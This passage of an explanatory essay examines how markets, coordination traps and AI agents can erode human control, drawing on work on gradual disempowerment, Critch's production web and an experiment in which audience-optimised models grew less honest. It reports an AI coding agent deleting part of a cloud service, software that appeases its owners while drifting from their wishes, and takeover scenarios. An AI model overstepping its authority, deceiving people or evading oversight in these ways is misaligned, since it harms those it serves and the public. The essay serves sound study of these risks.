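# Markets, Coordination Systems and Tool-Using AI: How They Can Weaken or Extend Human Agency

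## What human agency is and how it can be lost

Human agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to set goals and achieve them. People exercise very little of it alone. A person who wants bread for breakfast relies on farmers, millers and shopkeepers, most of whom she will never meet, and on a market that fits their work to hers. A market is one kind of coordination system, which is anything that fits many people's actions together. Firms, states, voting rules and software protocols are others. Coordination systems let people achieve things that none of them could achieve alone, but they can also produce results that nobody chose and nobody can change alone.

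AI matters to human agency because it now acts for people as well as advising them. AI models search, pay, send messages and run code, which may let one person do more. The same abilities may also remove people from the decisions through which they jointly steer firms, markets and governments. Comparing these effects requires a clear idea of control, a term that writers on AI often use but seldom define.

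### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. A gambler who wins the lottery isn't in control of winning, because he couldn't have done it reliably. What counts as plausible depends on the time and the person. Landing on the moon was out of reach for most of history but a sensible goal by the middle of the twentieth century.

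Most of the AI literature treats loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people can still get the things they care about, such as a steady food supply. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, since software only has to disrupt what they were doing.

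They list four requirements. A driver with an excellent car, on her way to the airport, can illustrate all of them.

**Setting and re-setting goals.** When she meets heavy traffic, she can try another route, book a later flight, or call off the trip if the weather at her destination has become dangerous. Each time, she drops a lower goal to save a higher one. Chin and colleagues contrast this with a tourist who refuses to leave the planned route, and so misses the flight and then loses the holiday.

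Agency depends on a **working control loop**, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening by which someone steers towards a goal. The loop can break at any step. Low sun can blind a driver, drink can keep her from avoiding an obstacle she can see, or her brakes can fail. An institution's loop can break too, as when a bus company plans its routes from its timetable app's data and misses elderly passengers who don't use the app.

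The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system needs **enough variety of response** to match the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a day. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful heater may still leave the room cold if its owner has capped it to save fuel.

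**Sufficient alignment among the parts.** Many systems contain people with goals of their own. If a delivery driver steals the load, the company has lost control to him. If one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output, the firm gets only staff turnover. Goals need to be compatible only where they affect each other, so it doesn't matter to the company whether its driver is learning the guitar. Strict rules can improve alignment, but they also leave the driver fewer ways to respond when a road closes.

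Control in this sense belongs to particular people and operates at a particular level, so whether "people are in control" depends on which people and what they are controlling. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock without commanding each sheep. A delivery company that loses one truck can still make its deliveries by sending another.

When the driver is in a traffic jam, her individual capacity to act, meaning what she can achieve by her own choices with the tools and helpers she has, is still high. Her car is fast and its brakes are good. But she is stuck in a jam that she is helping to make, because she and the other drivers lack collective control, which is the ability of a group to choose, and later change, the outcomes its members jointly produce.

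The drivers as a group fail nearly every requirement. They all want shorter journeys but have no procedure for settling on a goal. Each sees the car ahead, but none can act on the state of the whole road. Each can brake or turn off, but cannot add a lane or stagger everyone's departure. Their goals conflict because they want the same stretch of road at the same hour. Giving them all better cars would not clear the jam. A city government that can charge for the road at rush hour, or open a bus lane, has the loop that the drivers lack. Even with the same cars, drivers who can vote that government out have some collective control over the jam.

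### Acting alone, through others and together

The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three forms of agency. In individual agency, people act on what they can control themselves, for example by driving a car. In proxy agency, they get others, who have the means or the knowledge, to act on their behalf, as when someone calls a taxi. In collective agency, they pool their skills and resources and act together, as residents do when they campaign for a railway line. The forms mix easily. When residents elect a council, for example, they act collectively to choose a proxy.

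*The convergence paradox* (2026), an article on generative AI and human agency, treats reliance on such AI as proxy agency because the person gets a result through the system's capabilities instead of her own. Bandura thought that relying on proxies saves effort that is better spent elsewhere but may leave a person's own competence undeveloped.

Acting through a proxy involves delegation, which means giving another person or an AI the authority to decide or act in one's place. The agent acts on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or an organisation. The agent's interests may differ from the principal's, a long-standing difficulty known as the principal–agent problem. For example, a taxi driver who earns by the minute has a reason to take a longer route.

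A tool-using AI is an AI model that can operate software, search, pay, send messages or run code as well as produce text. An AI agent is a tool-using AI that pursues a goal over many steps without asking a person before each one. If the driver tells a model to move her booking to the evening flight and it does so, it is a tool-using AI. If she tells it to get her to Lisbon by tomorrow night, and it watches the traffic, cancels one ticket, buys another and books a hotel, it is also an AI agent, and she is its principal.

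*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes AI as a tool that executes commands from AI as a delegate that pursues goals with considerable independence. It treats AI agents as a resource that can amplify human agency, so it matters who has them. An AI need not have wishes or consciousness to count as an agent. Chin and colleagues attribute goals to an AI when its behaviour is goal-directed enough, regardless of its inner life.

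Delegating to an AI agent can let a person or organization do more while weakening their control over what is done. Chin and colleagues recount that in December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Amazon had inadvertently given the agent enough authority to do this.

### A voter, an investor and a patient

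Ordinary cases put some strain on these definitions.

A voter whose candidate wins by twenty points achieves her goal, but she did not control the result, because it would have been the same had she stayed at home. A voter on the losing side did not control it either, since his goal was out of reach. Yet the electorate as a whole may be firmly in control, because it chose a government, the choice took effect, and it can choose differently next time. Collective control therefore does not require any single member's action to be decisive, but it does require that the vote can change something and that it happens often enough. Chin and colleagues note that elections happen at fixed intervals while opinion changes constantly, so a government can drift far from the public before anyone can correct it.

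An investor in an index fund, which holds the shares of every company on some list, wants the market's return at low cost and reliably gets it. She makes real choices about which fund to hold, how much to put in and when to sell, but she does not control the conduct of the companies she partly owns. The fund's manager usually casts the votes that come with the shares. Millions of investors like her may together own a large part of a company and still have no collective control over it, because nothing in the arrangement combines their views into a decision the way a ballot does for voters.

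By this definition, a patient who takes her doctor's advice has probably gained control, because she reaches her own goal of recovery more reliably with the doctor than without. Chin and colleagues use the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's term "control paradox" for this, meaning that giving up control at a lower level can be the way to keep it at a higher one. Her control is more secure if she can notice that the treatment is failing, ask for a second opinion, refuse, or change doctors. If she can do none of these, her recovery depends entirely on the doctor's good intentions and skill, and she no longer has control even if she recovers. The same distinction applies when an AI gives the advice, but many patients may then be taking it from the same model, which makes a second opinion less of a check.

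### Who holds control after people lose it

An AI might seize control. In this familiar scenario, a capable system with its own goals acts abruptly, perhaps after a period of deception, to gain a decisive advantage. On the road, the equivalent would be software that takes over the traffic lights and prevents people from regaining control of them.

A few people might gain control by using AI that works exactly as they intend and denying everyone else the same advantage. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts, considers this more likely than an AI takeover. In a collection of expert essays from the Pew Research Center, he predicts that existing power structures will take control of AI systems from the start.

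People might also lose control to a process that nobody directs, as the drivers do in the jam. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. The paper argues that this could happen without a coordinated bid for power by any AI.

The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who hijacks the traffic lights has to be defeated, and people who close the fast lane can in principle be made to open it, but a jam has no culprit whose removal would end it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise distinguishes autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment, because each may have its own causes and need its own safeguards.

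They also caution against calling every transfer of authority a disaster. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people stay alive and even prosper. Like the patient, people can delegate without being permanently disempowered, so long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

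What follows is mainly about processes that nobody steers. It also discusses how a few people gain power over others where that is relevant, which is fairly often, because a process that nobody designed can still leave some people in control of things that others must pay to use.

### The objection that nobody ever had control

Some writers think the worry about losing control rests on a mistake. The engineer Edward Lee concludes in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. In his view, technology evolves much as species do. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany: builders copy the boats that come home, so the sea determines which designs survive. Lee thinks software engineers mostly supply the mutations. Steering technology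 is difficult, in his view, because each decision changes the options that follow.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *No One Rules The World*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that technologies have mostly appeared once someone somewhere wanted them enough, whatever everyone else thought. In *On Technological Destiny*, the policy writer Dean Ball denies that there is any "we" who decides such things, or any way to vote on them. Three writers from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. *Water Above the Ocean* quotes their passage in order to dispute it.

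Much of this is true. Chin and colleagues themselves accept that humanity has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. But as an argument that control cannot be lost, it counts only complete control as control, and nobody has complete control over anything. The driver steers the car even though she did not choose where the road goes. Lee concedes at the end that incentives and penalties can nudge technology, and that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. A crew that can reliably turn a supertanker to a heading it chooses controls the ship, in Chin and colleagues' sense of the word. Some social theorists would replace control with "attunement", meaning watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, and Chin and colleagues similarly reply that this looks very much like a control loop.

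They also give a counterexample to the claim that humanity as a whole controls nothing. Scientists detected that industrial gases called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and once the bans took effect the layer began to recover. Humanity as a whole had sensed a problem, decided what to do and intervened. The case was favourable because industry could find substitutes for CFCs, so it gives little assurance that people could do the same with a technology as general as AI. But it does show that humanity had some control, which can shrink.

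In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago responds to Mechanize by rejecting total determinism and arguing that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The essay *the choice transition* takes a middle position, that humanity cannot yet coordinate well enough to choose its path fully but is not fully blind either. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee asks how much humans control technology, which is a better question than whether they do.

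Besides, most of the control at stake belongs to electorates, unions, firms and patients rather than to humanity as a whole, and an electorate that voted out its government last year plainly had some. The objection still holds against careless claims of loss. To say that AI has taken away people's control over an outcome, one has to show that they could once have changed it. In many cities, drivers had no control over rush-hour traffic long before they had navigation apps, so one could not say that the apps took it away.

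## How markets and other coordination systems produce outcomes nobody chose

Coordination systems often work well with nobody in charge, and prices are the classic case. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the hard economic problem for a society is to use knowledge that no single mind possesses. A panel of experts may be able to collect most scientific knowledge, but only the shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and only the manager knows which of her machines is idle. Such knowledge goes stale quickly, and it is lost in statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, provided they can learn enough about the rest of the economy to fit their plans to everyone else's.

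Prices let people adjust to changes they don't know about. Suppose that a tin mine closes, or that someone finds a new use for tin. The owner of a cannery sees only that tin costs more. She doesn't need to know why, which Hayek thought was significant. She uses less tin or switches to glass, which makes glass more expensive, so other people who use glass use less of it too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without an order from anyone, and perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. Hayek didn't think the adjustment was perfect, but he called it a marvel.

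Prices do a great deal for individual capacity to act. The cannery owner can use what only she knows, and through the price she also draws on the knowledge of miners she will never meet. (The argument assumes that nobody could gather all this knowledge in one place, which AI may change.)

Markets do much less for collective control. Hayek wanted to "dispense with the need of conscious control", but a system in which nobody chooses the overall result can also cause harm that nobody chose. Villagers downstream of a tin mine, for example, know that their river has turned orange. Hayek prized this kind of local knowledge, but it doesn't affect the price of tin unless the villagers can charge the mine or sue it.

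### Why two firms drop a safeguard that both want

Suppose two firms use AI to decide on loans, and each employs people to review the decisions. A firm that drops human review saves money and answers faster, so it takes customers from a rival that keeps it. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and both lose money to bad loans and lawsuits. Their profits are as follows.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
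|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps review, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Either way, A earns more by dropping review. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

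Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two managers think human review is good and agree to keep it, their agreement won't hold, because each gains by breaking it. The bad result is also stable, because once both firms have dropped review, a firm that brings it back alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1.

If a regulator fines firms more than 2 for dropping review, keeping it becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Repeated competition can also help. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Let p be the chance, each year, that the two will still be competing the next year. Keeping review is then worth 3/(1 − p) in expected profit. Dropping it earns 5 in the first year and 2 a year after that, which is worth 5 + 2p/(1 − p). Keeping review is at least as profitable as dropping it if p is 2/3 or more. This works only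 if each firm can see what the other is doing, but a firm can cut its internal review quietly.

Escaping a prisoner's dilemma can hurt people outside it. Two shops that undercut each other are in one, but their customers benefit from the lower prices, which is why governments forbid shops to agree on prices. Whether the lenders' trap is harmful also depends on how it affects the borrowers, who are not in the table.

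### Traps with many players

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected more than a dozen such traps, from arms races to scientific publishing, in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He took the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He doesn't believe Moloch exists, but he thinks treating the system as a person makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

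In each trap, people compete for something, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or fail. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. Alexander imagines rats on a fertile island who have time to make art. As they multiply, food runs short, and the rats who give up art to look for food survive in greater numbers, until no artists remain.

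Where competition is weaker, people who hold out can survive but cannot improve the system by themselves. A scientist who is alone in adopting stricter statistics will publish fewer striking results, so few want to go first, even if most would be happy for everyone to switch at once. Punishment can also keep people obeying rules they all hate. Alexander imagines a country where all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rules.

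Alexander suggests four reasons why such common traps haven't made life much worse. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough to let people be inefficient. Physical limits restrict how far people can be exploited, since even a slave owner has to let them sleep. Many competitions reward those who serve other people. People can also coordinate to avoid the traps.

His example of a competition that serves people is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia, which has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. But if the owner finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, the plantation can keep selling to them while harming them.

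Alexander expects technology to wear away the first three restraints, leaving coordination, by which he means laws, professional codes, religions and friendships. Negotiated bargains could also count. But the people who run such institutions compete for votes, money and posts, so they can fall into traps too. Alexander has some sympathy for the old argument that a monarch could avoid these traps because he has no rivals, though he admits that the monarch might be someone like Stalin. Readers replied that even a dictator has to compete for the loyalty of his generals.

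Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, a blogger's reply, calls this too pessimistic. It suggests that Alexander assumes people are 100% selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be nearly enough to change the outcome. The example of the two lenders provides a rough check. Suppose each lender values its rival's profit at 5% of its own. If both keep review, each values the result at 3.15. A lender that drops review alone values its result at 5.05, so it still has reason to drop review. A 5% concern for the rival would change that decision only if dropping review alone earned less than 3.1 instead of 5, which suggests that mild goodwill changes people's choices only when they have little to gain by acting selfishly.

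A better reason to doubt this pessimism is that competition in few real markets is as fierce as on the rats' island. A firm with loyal customers or a patent can act on its scruples for years and stay in business. How much people lose to these traps therefore depends on how fierce the competition is, which varies greatly between industries.

### Processes that run whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) focused on the process in such cases. An agent-agnostic process produces much the same result whoever fills the roles in it, and a robust one also recovers from disturbances. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the rest keep going and she hurries to catch up. The group still arrives even though leaders and followers change places on the way. Talking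 the whole group out of going may even be easier than talking one person out of it.

Critch applied this to an imagined future he calls the production web. It begins when competing technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it decide faster and bargain better, and the others fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start to trade with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm's software then learns engineering, including how to upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their human workers with software and robots. The workers leave with generous payments.

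Few people object at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by humans are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts that look for harm to consumers find only low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

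Critch then varies the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. He describes competitive pressure as the control loop that keeps the story on course, because it eliminates slower ways of producing things in whatever order they appear.

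We can therefore test a real case by imagining any participant replaced by someone with different aims and asking whether the outcome would change. Replacing one driver in the traffic jam would not change the jam. A lender that hires a manager devoted to human review will earn 1 until its owners dismiss her or its customers leave. But if one lender has nine-tenths of the market, a new manager there could change a great deal, and campaigners would be right to focus on her.

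The test also shows when a human in the loop makes a difference. In another of Critch's stories, two hostile countries each threaten to annihilate the other if they detect an attack, and a faulty detector starts a war that kills everyone. In one version software launches the weapons, and in the other human officers do, under instructions to retaliate whenever the detector reports an attack. The officers add nothing to human control if they follow those instructions, but real officers sometimes don't. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. A less sceptical officer might have reported an attack, so that process was less agent-agnostic than its formal rules implied.

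Critch draws two kinds of remedy from his stories and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to make sure that each AI system and company has strong preferences against harming people. The other is to reduce the pressure to compete and give the participants better ways to cooperate. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes protect people, such as the routines of organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents. A reader who admired the post thought it made the economy look too efficient, since large firms can put off a profitable change for years and customers may rebel against it. If that objection is right, the production web would develop more slowly and be less certain, but the test would stay the same.

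### Would a loyal firm turn on its owners?

Several AI researchers made a more basic objection in the discussion of the post. Shareholders own firms, so a firm's AI that did what they wanted would pay them, warn them when things were going wrong, and make sure they had water to drink. Competition may force a firm to produce and invest a great deal, but that doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. On this view, competition alone cannot explain the disaster, which comes from AI that is disloyal to its principals.

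The objectors also thought that owners could protect themselves at little cost. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income and one cautious owner reinvests only 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, she still has about 69% of her original share when the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold. The objectors added that a few governments have authority over most of the leading companies, and that loyal AI advisers would warn them in time.

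Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The software may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board goes ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect loyalty as perfect, since a system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right still gets about a hundred wrong in every million.

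His critics answered, correctly, that software which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Competition explains why boards would accept less and less oversight, as in the lenders' dilemma, but not why the firms stop paying their owners or carry on when the owners want them to stop. That behavior requires software that pursues something other than its owners' wishes. Critch agreed that the story would be much less plausible if either the failure to coordinate or the software's disloyalty were removed.

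But the objection applies only to harm to owners. A firm that is loyal to its shareholders can still poison a river that other people drink from, and many people own no shares. Even an investor in an index fund, who owns a little of everything, may suffer from the combined effects of her companies each raising its own share price. These harms can occur without a disloyal machine, but extinction probably requires one, because shareholders would die too.

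Competition may also help make the software disloyal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the texts for falsehoods and other harmful content. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

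Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the headline figures make the harm sound larger than it was. El and Zou's most striking result, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The same training cut Llama's rate from 7.8% to 5.5%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. In one case, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches won barely more than half of their contests, so the falsehoods gave it almost no advantage.

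Even so, training these models to succeed with an audience usually made them somewhat less honest, despite instructions to be truthful. A firm that trained its sales software this way could end up deceiving customers without anyone in the firm deciding to. The experiment can't show how far rival firms would push each other toward such deception, because it didn't include rival firms responding to each other over time.

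### Whether markets and firms have goals of their own

People often talk as if the market wanted something. Whether a market can want things affects how people should respond to it, since they can argue with an agent, hold it to a promise or punish it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups are agents, and support this with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members of a bank's committee are deciding whether to let an AI approve loans without human review. They agree that the bank should drop review only if the AI is accurate enough and the bank can reverse the AI's mistakes.

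| | Is the AI accurate enough? | Can the bank reverse mistakes? | Should it drop review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chloe** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee accepts each of the two premises by two votes to one but rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin, even though each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of views for the group if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' views on that question alone.

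A committee that must give its reasons to a regulator has to resolve the contradiction. It might vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows. That procedure is reasonable, but it leads the committee to drop human review even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

List and Pettit argue that such a group has a view of its own, because nobody could work out its position from how the members would vote on that question. They count it as an agent if it also has aims and acts on its views and aims in a reasonably coherent way. Many firms seem to qualify, because their boards adopt plans, notice when a plan conflicts with an earlier commitment, and revise one or the other.

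A market probably doesn't qualify as an agent. Traders remove some inconsistencies. If tin is cheaper in one port than in another, someone will buy it there and sell it in the other. But no part of the market has an aim for the tin trade as a whole, and the traders have no procedure for reconsidering one. Having a control loop doesn't seem enough to make something an agent, since a thermostat has one. Critch acknowledged that his agent-agnostic processes could be defined as agents, but he chose not to do so because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth.

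The losing members of the bank's committee can ask it to reopen the question, and the regulator can challenge its reasons. A person who dislikes how the tin market affects her river has no such body to appeal to. She needs a government, or another group that can act, to change the rules for trading tin.

### Summaries that people live by

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people mistake AI for an agent, much as they do markets and states. It classes large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which condense information so that many people can use it. A price, an election result and a figure for national income each sum up what millions of people know, want or do, and each leaves a great deal out. A large model similarly condenses the text and pictures that people have made. Someone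 who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

Even without competition, outcomes can go unchosen because people rely on a summary that omits something they need to control. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building up. Some people may also profit from what a summary omits. The historian William Cronon recounts that merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt they were losing out but found it hard to explain how.

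People have corrected some of these systems. Farrell and colleagues mention deposit insurance, securities regulators, election law and libel law, and note that all of these took long effort to establish. The comparison gives some reason to think that people could correct AI models too, though we can infer little from it about whether they would do so in time.

The comparison with market prices fits AI agents less well, because an agent can act, for example by buying tin. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future AI might be more like an agent, but insisted that large models were fundamentally different and that making them bigger would not change this. Developers have since built agents on large models, so a large model can now both summarize what other people know and serve as the working part of a system that trades, negotiates and writes software.

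Shared models complicate the test of replacing a participant. If most lenders use the same model to decide on loans, replacing any one lender may change nothing, but the company that trains the model could change how all of them lend at once.

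## Whether institutions serve people only while they need them

Nobody controls a whole market, and few people have much say over a large firm or a government. Yet in many countries these systems together feed, house and protect most people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this largely to the systems' need for people. Employers need workers, shops need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they all have a reason to treat people at least tolerably. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could happen if AI weakened that reason by becoming able to do the work, fight the wars and earn the taxable profits.

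They make six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems satisfy human wants fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
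4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can cause losses in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

The drift away from serving people doesn't depend on who is in charge, because firms and states that resist it lose out to those that don't. In this respect it resembles Critch's agent-agnostic processes.

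Kulveit and colleagues' first claim concerns only whether a system gives people what they want, leaving aside whether it is just. They accept that states have seized property and committed genocide. But even the worst regimes depended on human labour, which left people with some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A regime that automated this labour might survive without meeting those needs.

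### Influence that people have without trying

A city's bus passengers influence the service explicitly when they complain to the council or vote it out. The drivers influence it implicitly, without trying to, because the city has to offer pay and hours that enough people will accept. If software drives the buses, the council can still listen to complaints, but it no longer has to offer terms that drivers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may well matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

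People can influence companies through what they buy, whether or not they mean to. Someone who boycotts a clothing brand is trying to change it, but even choosing a coat because it is warmer affects what manufacturers make.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Payment for labour makes up about 60%, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The two figures overlap because the first measures who uses the output and the second measures who earns income from producing it. Most people can afford to buy things mainly because they can do paid work, so if AI did that work, many would lose their wages and then their influence as customers.

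Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI increasingly does both, and employers have reasons to prefer it even when it is no better than a person. They can copy it cheaply and run it all night, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Expecting this change can speed it up. If students expect software to take over accounting work, fewer will study accounting, and firms will spend less on training those who do. A few years later there will be fewer good accountants, so firms will need the software more.

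The argument about culture is that ideas and customs spread from person to person. People pass on recipes because they are useful and chain letters out of fear. Both spread only through living people, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful creed could keep spreading after it has lost its human followers.

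Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as a small early case of culture that no longer needs a human audience. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so the case shows only that models can preserve and reproduce a cultural pattern, not that culture can do without a human audience.

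States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed rulers to govern more responsively. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated weapons would remove that check, and AI surveillance might let the police prevent protests.

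Need alone doesn't protect people, though. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and got it by force. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that many states built primary schools to teach obedience after frightening outbreaks of violence. People gain influence when they can withhold what others need, for example by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay. The second claim therefore needs qualifying, because AI takes the most influence from people who can now refuse, and rights that don't depend on their work, such as a vote or a share in a company, could make up for some of the loss.

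### How losses in one system spread

The three systems can correct each other, as when a government regulates firms or public opinion restrains a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread through these connections. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence politicians and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

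How much influence people lose depends heavily on the strength of these connections. Suppose AI reduces people's influence in each of the three systems by ten points, and every point lost in one system then removes a quarter of a point from each of the other two. Each system loses another five points, then two and a half, and so on, for a total loss of 20 points. If every lost point removes 0.4 points from each of the others, the total is 50. At half a point, the losses never shrink, and people end up with no influence.

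Nobody has measured these effects, so the fifth claim could describe either a setback or a collapse. The connections can also help people. Those who start out rich and free can pay for good journalism and elect governments that protect their property. Because the connections can amplify change in either direction, the argument depends on the claim that firms, states and individuals all have reasons to hand work over to AI at about the same time.

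Culture may be the hardest of the three to predict. Wealth doesn't guarantee control of it, since a billionaire can pick up bad ideas from an anonymous account whose owner has almost no money. On the other hand, if AI makes engaging writing and video very cheap, a group with 1% of the total budget might produce material nearly as attractive as everyone else's, so people who want to defend human interests could still find an audience.

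### Twice as rich, with a fifth of the share

Disempowerment doesn't have to make people poor. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the income that people direct only doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income that people direct | 90 | 180 |
| The rest | 10 | 820 |
| People's share | 90% | 18% |

People in this economy have become twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to a fifth of what it was. This is relative disempowerment, a shrinking share of influence even as wealth rises. Absolute disempowerment means being unable to secure even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative kind with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

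A smaller share matters most for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose that buyers get farmland in proportion to what they spend on it, and that people need 30% of it to feed themselves. If the rest of the economy spends 82 on farmland, a tenth of its income, people can get their 30% for about 35 of their 180. But if the rest spends 500, perhaps to cover the fields with solar panels and data centres, people would get only 26% even if they spent all 180, and would go hungry in an economy ten times richer than before. So a small share leads to absolute disempowerment only if others want much of the same land, energy or water and no law reserves enough for people.

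The table doesn't show who directs the other 820. If a thousand families own the firms that earn it and can spend it as they like, people still direct the whole economy, but inequality among them has grown enormously. That could be very bad for everyone else, but it isn't a loss of human control. This is true whether the families consume the money or reinvest it, so long as they could change their minds. People would lose control of the 820 only if ownership stopped giving the owners control.

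### Why ownership might stop giving control

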